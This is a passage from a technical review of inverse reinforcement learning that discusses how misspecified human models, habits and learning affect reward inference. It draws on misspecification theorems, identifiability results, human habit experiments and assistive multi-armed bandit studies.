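*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to attention. Its simulated drivers notice only some of the objects on the road and plan as if the others did not exist. What they notice depends on how useful an object is for planning, the effort of attending to it and a personal bias. The rewards are known: 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers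 with different biases and estimated each driver's biases from 125 trips. They recovered the bias towards cones well but the bias towards parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their bias, so the observer learns least about biases where mistakes are penalised most.

A planner's output for one reward doesn't logically determine its output for another, so the observer has to assume that the person works the same way in both tasks. Human data cast doubt on this assumption, because perseveration and the controller weight both vary widely between tasks. Even treating a reward as known requires assuming that people care only about that reward, but some, such as Nisan and Noti's overbidders, may also enjoy winning for its own sake.

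### Conclusions that every plausible model supports

A cautious observer could keep several explanations and act only on the conclusions they share. The three explanations of smoking make the same prediction about how often the person will smoke but differ on whether smoking is good for them, so the observer could not give any advice.

The feasible-reward-set approach of Kim and colleagues applies the same caution without listing human models. Given an upper limit ε on each demonstrator's shortfall, the observer keeps every reward R that satisfies

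(best average reward under R) − (demonstrator's average reward under R) ≤ ε

for all demonstrators at once. To make the limits meaningful, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for not smoking and 0 for smoking. Someone who smokes on 95% of occasions then falls short by 0.95, so the observer must set ε to at least 0.95 to keep the true reward in the set, but the set then contains every possible reward. If the observer sets ε at 0.5, the set contains only rewards that value smoking at 0.24 or more, which excludes the true reward. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance, but tightening would make the estimate worse for this smoker.

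The method works much better when demonstrators make different mistakes in pursuit of the same goal. In one simulation, each of 20 demonstrators crossed a grid knowing about only one of its 20 portals. Under the recovered reward, the truly best policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. Under a reward inferred by a standard likelihood method, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

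In a second test, each of five synthetic demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model learned to score their answers. With all five demonstrators, the feasible-set version scored a perfect answer above a slightly flawed one 75% of the time. The likelihood method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance, because it rewards whatever demonstrators do often, including their mistakes.

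These results also needed an assumption from outside the demonstrations. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it is always in the feasible set, like the zero reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing such a reward by picking the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse.

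### How much a slightly wrong model matters

In practice, observers pick a human model and hope it is close enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

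In the worst case, a human model that is only slightly wrong can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for any assumed model and any record of continuous actions, such as how hard someone pressed a pedal. They construct a demonstrator whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as you like, in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Under their true reward, this demonstrator is unusually likely to choose actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. The intervals contain all the data but are too narrow to have much effect on the divergence between the demonstrator and the model. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a real person's bias is unlikely to line up with the observer's record in this way.

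Their second theorem is more encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

It requires that a single reward fits the data best, and that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple maze that breaks this rule because going up is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not in between.

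For example, suppose someone is indifferent between coffee and tea but picks coffee 60% of the time because it is on the nearer shelf. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 will infer that the reward for coffee is 0.41 higher than the reward for tea. If the true difference could be up to 2 in either direction, and the shelf always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, c is about 0.08 and the theorem limits the error to 0.73. If the difference could be as large as 5, the limit rises to 3.0, because when someone almost always picks coffee, a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in reward.

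In Hong and colleagues' experiments with three gridworlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward, consistent with the encouraging theorem. One test simulated a demonstrator who was still learning to land, but it used policies frozen at different stages of training, so the demonstrator was unskilled but not changing. Giles and Chan's demonstrator did change while the observer watched, and using the wrong model ruined the inference.

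Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer modelled the players as a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation policy, and it inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as the share of the imitation policy increased. This is rare evidence from real human mistakes where the reward is known. But increasing that share could only bring the model closer to how people actually played, because the imitation policy was trained on their play. Someone improving a model of human behaviour by hand could correct one bias and still increase the overall error.

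### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the human model are harmless when data are unlimited. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if the inferred reward makes the same policies optimal as the true reward, and by their stricter standard if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

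| Observer's model | Gets the best policies right if the person | Gets the whole ranking right if the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-rational | Sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational with any positive β |
| Perfectly optimal | Matches the model exactly | Never |
| Maximises reward plus an entropy bonus λ | Meets a condition with no simple description | Follows the same rule with any positive λ |

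The Boltzmann model thus has the weakest requirement of the three. It will identify coffee as the favourite of someone with many biases, as long as they have coffee most often when coffee is best. But someone whose tea routine outweighs a mild preference for coffee does not meet even this requirement.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate γ or wrong transition dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct γ need not give a nearly correct ranking of policies. They had presumed in the first paper that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in γ, the distance can reach 0.5, which they consider very large.

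Reward shaping explains why a small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the person discounts by 0.98 per step and the observer assumes 0.99. The observer will treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state. For this person, only 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is neutral, which leaves a difference of 0.01Φ(s′) between the two rewards. If Φ is 1,000 at the office and 0 elsewhere, that difference is a bonus of 10 for every arrival at the office, and the observer can't tell from the data whether the person's reward includes it. A prior against very large shaping terms would exclude this case. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided the true reward is still among them.

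They also prove that, for any human model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward almost the full distance of 1. Even a distance of 1 can correspond to a small loss for the person. With β = 1, someone who picks coffee 50.5% of the time values it at 0.02 more than tea, and someone who picks it 49.5% of the time values it at 0.02 less. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance is 1, but either person would lose only 0.02 if an assistant served the wrong drink. If β were 0.01, the same choices would imply a difference of 2, and an observer who doesn't know β can't tell which case applies.

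The two groups disagree mainly about which errors to count. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, so reversing the ranking of two nearly equal drinks counts as a small error. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny between rewards that rank options in opposite orders and huge between rewards that rank them the same way. They add that in most real problems more than one reward fits best, which violates Hong and colleagues' first condition. This second objection is especially strong for models with habits or learning, where the same behavior can be explained by a stronger habit and a weaker taste, or by a higher learning rate and a smaller reward. Hong and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem because the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

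Observers can also be wrong about which options the person had. For example, if someone drinks tea for a week because the coffee has run out, an observer who thinks there is still coffee will think they prefer tea. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

### When irrational choices reveal more

A person's mistakes can also help the observer infer their reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight departures from perfect planning, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each simulated person navigated random ten-state environments, and the observer inferred the reward from 64 candidates. When the observer knew the exact bias, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that revealed the reward better than perfectly rational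 behaviour did. Optimism worked best, and the exception was a bias based on how people perceive gains and losses.

Irrationality helps reward inference when it makes behaviour vary more with the reward. A perfectly rational person always chooses coffee, whether it is worth one or two units more than tea. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a Boltzmann-rational person's policy fully reveals the reward, while rational behaviour gives no information about it.

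In a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching this driver gave the observer about one bit of information, enough to narrow four equally likely rewards to two.

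An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality often did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a bigger one is too far away for them to see. The observer concludes that the bigger reward can't be worth much more.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was an improvement. This supports modelling a known bias roughly rather than leaving it out, but all the people were simulated, and none of the biases involved memory of earlier choices. Giles and Chan's results suggest that a rough model of learning is also better than none. Perseveration is less promising, because a tendency to repeat any choice, good or bad, does not itself depend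 on the reward.

### Human models learned from choice data

Researchers can train a neural network to find patterns in people's choices instead of assuming a particular bias in advance. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted choices better than classical learning models and as well as much larger networks did. Because the networks are so small, researchers can plot how each outcome changes a network's state and look for patterns that earlier models left out.

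Such a network could serve as a human model in IRL. It predicts the probability of each next choice from past choices and rewards, so an observer could replay someone's history under each candidate reward function, as with a Q-learner. But the rewards in its training data were known amounts of money, points, food or drink. The observer would have to assume that the person responds to a habit with no external reward, or to a good film, as they would to a reward of some particular size.

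Learning the planner and the reward together is harder. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe the method's benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality as very limited.

Even a network that predicted someone's choices perfectly would not remove the difficulty, because it would give the observer the person's policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises even when the policy is known. The observer could predict every one of the smoker's cigarettes and still not know whether the smoker loves smoking, is indifferent to it or wishes they could stop. A unit in the network whose activity rises with each cigarette could represent either a stored value or a choice trace.

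A neural network can show that a human model is wrong. If it predicts someone's choices far better than the Boltzmann rule does, that person is doing something the rule leaves out, and an observer who uses the rule anyway will attribute some of that behavior to the person's preferences.

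## Experiments and assistance that separate the explanations

The three explanations of the smoker's habit (a taste, a routine and an outdated stored value) could equally explain why someone has coffee on 95% of mornings. A fourth explanation is that the person may have drunk too little tea to know whether they prefer it. These four explanations predict different reactions to a change.

| Change | Wants coffee | Repeats past choices | Follows a stored value | Has not learned enough |
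| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee loses its worth, and the test serves none | Stops choosing it | Carries on | Carries on | Stops if they know which choice brings coffee |
| The person has to take tea for a while | Returns to coffee | Moves to tea | Returns to coffee, unless tea is better than before | Moves to tea if it beats their low estimate |
| The person sees what tea would have given them | No change | No change | Changes if merely seeing an outcome updates the value | Moves to tea if it looks better |
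| The person has to choose very fast | More random errors | Falls back on the old choice | Falls back on the old choice | More random errors |
| The coffee and tea buttons swap | Moves to the new button | Stays with the old button | Stays until experience corrects the value | Moves after learning of the swap |

These predictions follow from the models, and no single row separates all four columns. Spoiling the coffee, for example, does not distinguish a routine from a stored value.

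Forcing some choices separates the explanations. Let β = 1. A person who values coffee 3 more than tea chooses it 95% of the time, and so does an indifferent person with φ = 3 and a fully built-up trace for coffee. Suppose coffee runs out for ten mornings and both drink tea instead. With τ = 0.2, the indifferent person's trace for tea rises to 0.89 and their trace for coffee falls to 0.11. When coffee returns, they choose it 9% of the time, while the coffee lover still chooses it 95% of the time. A third person values coffee at 3 and tea at 0, but they have never tried tea, which is actually worth 4 to them. With α = 0.2, ten cups raise their estimate of tea to 3.57, and they then choose coffee 36% of the time. If they had found the tea poor, only the indifferent person would have switched to it.

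This calculation assumes that a forced choice strengthens the trace as much as a free one, which may be wrong. The test also can't distinguish someone who repeats choices from someone who enjoys sameness.

Showing people the outcome of the option they didn't choose changes what they know without changing what they have done, so it should affect a learner but not a choice trace. This works well for slot machines. With tea, the person would have to drink some to learn the outcome, which is close to choosing it.

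### Changing what actions lead to

Swapping two buttons is a simple case of observing the same person in two environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what this can reveal about a person who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus λ. In a single environment, reward shaping leaves the observer free to pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then explains the observed policy π:

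R(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

A second environment can separate what an action is worth now from what it leads to. Suppose a commuter with λ = 1 can take a park street to a café or the high street to a bakery, and takes the park street on 82% of mornings. Then the city reroutes both streets, so that the park street ends at the bakery and the high street at the café. The commuter now takes the park street on 38% of mornings. If d is how much better the park street is and e is how much better the café is, after discounting, then

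d + e = ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.5

d − e = ln(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.5

The street is worth 0.5 more and the café 1 more. Either layout alone would have fitted any split between them.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the whole reward, up to an added constant, if they are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

holds for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The marks over the letters refer to the second environment. In plain terms, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the observer fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can make the two results identical. The environments can differ in their transitions, their discount rates or both.

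*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a check for this that an observer can run in advance. The equations have one unknown value per state in each of the two environments, or 2|S| in total, and they determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Some pairs of environments always fail this check. For example, if a person's actions never affect the next state, an observer cannot learn how much they enjoy sunshine from their choices between a coat and an umbrella.

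The theorem also requires the same reward in both environments, optimal behaviour apart from the entropy bonus, and an observer who knows λ, both discount rates, all the transition probabilities and both policies. With real data, the environments must also differ enough to limit the effect of measurement error. If the rerouting had switched the destinations on only one morning in ten, the two log-odds would have differed by 0.2e instead of 2e, and the same measurement error would have caused ten times the error in e.

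A deadline can replace the second environment, because people choose differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show this for a reward that stays constant until the deadline and a final reward that the observer knows. A deadline of d + 1 steps is enough if actions have predictable results, the person can stay in the starting state, and every state is within d steps. For an observer who can design environments, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm that learns as much about the reward as theory allows from only a logarithmic number of experiments.

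Habit undermines this inference. If the commuter keeps taking the park street on 82% of mornings after the rerouting, the two equations give d = 1.5 and e = 0, so the observer concludes that the commuter loves the street and doesn't care about the café. But a routine, a stored value or ignorance of the new layout would each produce the same result. Waiting a few weeks before recording would remove the last two causes, but a strong routine could outlast the wait.

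### Spoiling an outcome

Evidence from rats suggests that long training makes behaviour insensitive to devaluation. The main support in people was an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues with 31 participants. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed to reproduce the effect in five attempts. The last column of the table shows how many times better the data fit a model in which the length of training does not affect sensitivity to devaluation.

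| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Support for no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | 1.8 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | 0.7 |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | 4.0 |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | 4.0 |
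| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | 3.7 |

In the first task, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist. People then pressed 74% less for that wrist and 2% less for the other. The noise experiment showed a slight hint of an effect, but the people with the most training adjusted as well as those with the least. The snack experiments copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, in which people eat one snack until they want no more. In New York, the three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times and the one-day group about 1,900 times, but both adjusted to a similar degree.

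These null results have two possible explanations. Three days may be too short to form a habit; de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which this took 66 days on average. Or people may form habits but override them when they have time to think.

De Wit and colleagues did see people press for devalued outcomes, especially snacks. Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues later repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of longer training, but most of their participants barely changed how much they pressed after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

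Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money, then announced that one of the two would now cost money. Among 107 people, longer training again had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation. A statistical grouping classed only 36 people as less sensitive, 24 of the 55 with one day of training and 12 of the 52 with three days, which is the opposite of what habit formation predicts. The less sensitive people also rated the devalued picture as more pleasant than the others did.

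Across individuals, the correlation between how much less they valued the outcome and how much their behaviour changed was 0.32. A reanalysis of the two snack datasets found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so other causes, including habit, could explain much of the behaviour, but they suggest that some people who seemed to act out of habit did so because they still wanted the outcome.

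A devaluation test works only if the experimenter knows that the particular person no longer values the outcome, which is close to what an IRL observer is trying to learn. The test therefore needs a separate check for each person, such as offering them the snack and seeing whether they eat it.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' phones and found that longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation, as expected. More engaged players stayed more goal-directed, even though they had more practice. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour instead of habit. De Wit and colleagues also cite studies in which people's model-based learning predicted their sensitivity to devaluation and their model-free learning did not. So an observer who measures someone's controller weight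 in a two-step task shouldn't expect it to show how long they will keep pursuing a devalued outcome.

Tests that break the link between action and outcome have been no better at detecting habits in people than tests that make the outcome less valuable. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this kind of test also did not detect any effect of three days' training.

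### Limiting the time to respond

If people override their habits, hurrying them should expose the habits. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019. Over four days, 22 people made 4,000 responses, pressing one of four keys for each of four symbols. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. Without time pressure, people needed about 44 trials to master the new arrangement, close to the 40 they needed after barely practising the old one.

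Next, they had to press a key exactly on the last of four tones, and the symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that last tone. When people had roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare, they often pressed the old key. In the first 0.3 seconds after an accurate response became possible, they pressed it about 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice. With more time, these errors mostly disappeared. Another 14 people practised for 20 days and made even more of these errors when rushed.

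Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between two responses. Leaving out guesses, the chance of pressing the old key at time t is

P(old key at t) = F_A(t) × [1 − F_B(t)]

F_A(t) is the chance that the habitual response is ready by time t, and F_B(t) is the chance that the planned response has replaced it by then. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the person presses the old key 63% of the time. A moment later, when they are 1 and 0.95, the person presses it 5% of the time. On this account, practice makes the old response ready sooner, so there is a longer period in which the person might press the old key.

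Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, asked whether time pressure would also make the devaluation test reveal habits. Two groups of 29 and 28 people had identical training, with 1,440 trials over six sessions. The first group then had to stop responding for a devalued outcome, and the second had to learn swapped responses. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, the swapped-response group was right on 64% of trials with swapped responses and 89% of the others. Errors on the swapped trials fell by 28 percentage points when people had more than a second to prepare.

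In the devaluation group, time pressure made much less difference. People correctly held back on about 83% of devalued trials even at the shortest times. An index that corrects for their general reluctance to press fell by only 0.06 between the shortest and longest times, compared with 0.41 for swapped responses. People's knowledge of which outcome followed which signal also dropped from 93% to 79% during training, and those who knew less tended to look more habitual. Someone who forgets what an action leads to can't stop doing it when the result loses its value, however carefully they plan.

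Rafei and colleagues had no group with minimal training, so their data can't show how much practice contributed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses within a single session of about an hour, though the researchers had to exclude 30 to 50% of participants.

Response times could help an IRL observer, since slow choices seem to reflect what people currently want better than rushed ones do. But speed alone is ambiguous, because people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. The remapping test doesn't separate a routine from a stored value either. During training, people repeated the correct key and succeeded with it, so either a routine or a stored value could have led them to press it again.

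### A robot that selects the option

An assistant can run some of these tests while it helps. In the assistive multi-armed bandit, which Chan and colleagues introduced alongside the inverse bandit, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, based on the options served so far and the rewards they brought.
2. The robot selects an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees the reward of the option that the robot selected. The robot never sees it.

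The robot tries to keep the person's total regret low. This is easy if the person already knows the payoffs and suggests the best option most often, because the robot can choose whatever the person has suggested most. Suppose coffee is worth 1 more than tea and the person suggests coffee 75% of the time. Chan and colleagues' bound then limits the expected number of times the robot serves the wrong drink to about 7.5, however long the arrangement lasts.

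The same rule can fail badly with a learner. Suppose coffee at home is always worth 0.5, while a café's coffee is worth 1 on 80% of visits and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.8. The person always suggests the option with the best average so far and begins with the café. The first cup is bad with probability 0.2. If it is, their average for the café is 0, so they suggest home. The robot breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, so it selects home too. Neither of them tries the café again, and the person loses an average of 0.3 a morning. After a year, the person has suggested the café once and home 364 times, which looks like an overwhelming preference for home.

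A robot can prevent this by exploring on the person's behalf. It keeps selecting every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise selects the most common suggestion. Suppose it chooses the café on mornings 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, and the first three of these cups are good. The person's average for the café passes 0.5 on morning 9, they begin suggesting it the next day, and by morning 17 it is their most common suggestion. Over 10,000 mornings, the schedule takes up only 1% of the time, so the average loss from exploring shrinks towards zero even if the café is bad.

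Chan and colleagues prove that this approach brings the average regret to zero if the person suggests the option with the best average more often than any other. Someone whose routine outweighs what they have learned doesn't meet that condition.

### Why a poor gambler can be easy to help

A person who stays with an option after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone. If one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, this person chooses the worse one a fifth of the time and averages 0.12 fewer wins per round than if they always chose the better one, however long they play. But with a robot that knows the strategy, they can do as well as the best possible learner. Each suggestion shows whether the robot's last choice won, so the robot can treat the suggestions purely as reports of rewards and run the best known algorithm on those rewards.

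The robot can infer whether a choice won by seeing whether the person repeats it, but only if rewards are either 0 or 1 and the person follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule exactly. A person who perseverates would sometimes repeat a choice after a loss, and the robot would record a win.

In general, a person's suggestions have to carry information about which option is best. With four options, the robot needs at least 0.8 bits of this information to choose wrongly at most 10% of the time. Chan and colleagues found that, across 12 simulated strategies, regret with assistance tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more information (a correlation of −0.82).

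They trained neural networks to act as the robot over 50 rounds with four options. The table shows how much each robot changed the simulated person's total reward, compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes another kind of learner | Robot assumes the person knows the payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | 3.75 | −2.21 to 0.94 | −1.97 |
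| Favours uncertain options, with noise | 2.43 | −1.19 to 2.51 | 1.28 |
| Takes the best average so far, with some random choices | 2.13 | −2.20 to −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Guesses each payoff at random from current beliefs, takes the highest | 0.60 | −1.53 to 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Balances exploration and reward optimally | −0.71 | −1.09 to −0.28 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the robot helped all four imperfect learners. Regret for the first of them fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the optimal learner alone. The optimal learner had nothing to gain, and it did slightly worse with the robot because the robot's training was imperfect. A robot that ignored learning did harm in four of the five cases.

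Assuming the wrong model of learning often did harm too, but the robot trained on people who choose the option with the best average so far helped all four imperfect learners, by between 0.33 and 2.13. This is encouraging for designers who don't know how a user learns, though real people may differ from all five strategies.

In another version, the robot moves first and either selects an option itself or lets the person choose. Robots trained with learners tried out the options for the person, watched what the person chose, and then settled on the apparent favourite. Robots trained with people who already knew the payoffs started by watching.

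Correcting a person's bias can also make results worse. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a cautious person and a robot with an exact model of that caution. When the risky option was better, the robot raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, still far below the 100.4 of an unbiased learner, and the increase was not quite statistically significant. When the safe option was better, the robot lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2.

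### When help changes the person

Each time the robot overrides a suggestion, it forces a choice on the person, which can build a routine. For example, after the robot has served the indifferent person with φ = 3 ten teas in a row, they suggest tea 91% of the time. A robot that explores and then watches would wrongly conclude that it had helped them discover a love of tea, or of coffee if it had served ten coffees instead.

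If the robot alternates the two drinks, the traces stay nearly equal, and the indifferent person suggests the latest drink only 58% of the time. Someone with no routine who has learned that tea is worth 1 more than the other drink suggests tea 73% of the time, whichever drink came last. So a robot can tell the two people apart much more easily if it mixes up its trials than if it explores in blocks.

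The robot's assistance also determines what a person can learn. If the robot never serves tea, the person can't revise a low estimate of how much they would like it, so their continued requests for coffee are no evidence that they would dislike tea. An observer who replays the person's experience must use the drinks the robot served, not the ones the person suggested.

If someone presses the coffee button and gets an excellent cup of tea, they might attribute their enjoyment to the tea or to the button. If they attribute it to the button, they will press it more, and the robot will treat each press as evidence that they want coffee.

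If the robot didn't help on some mornings, it would get a cleaner record, but some cups would be bad. How many unassisted mornings it would need is unknown, because the simulated people in these studies had no choice traces and always credited the option that the robot selected.
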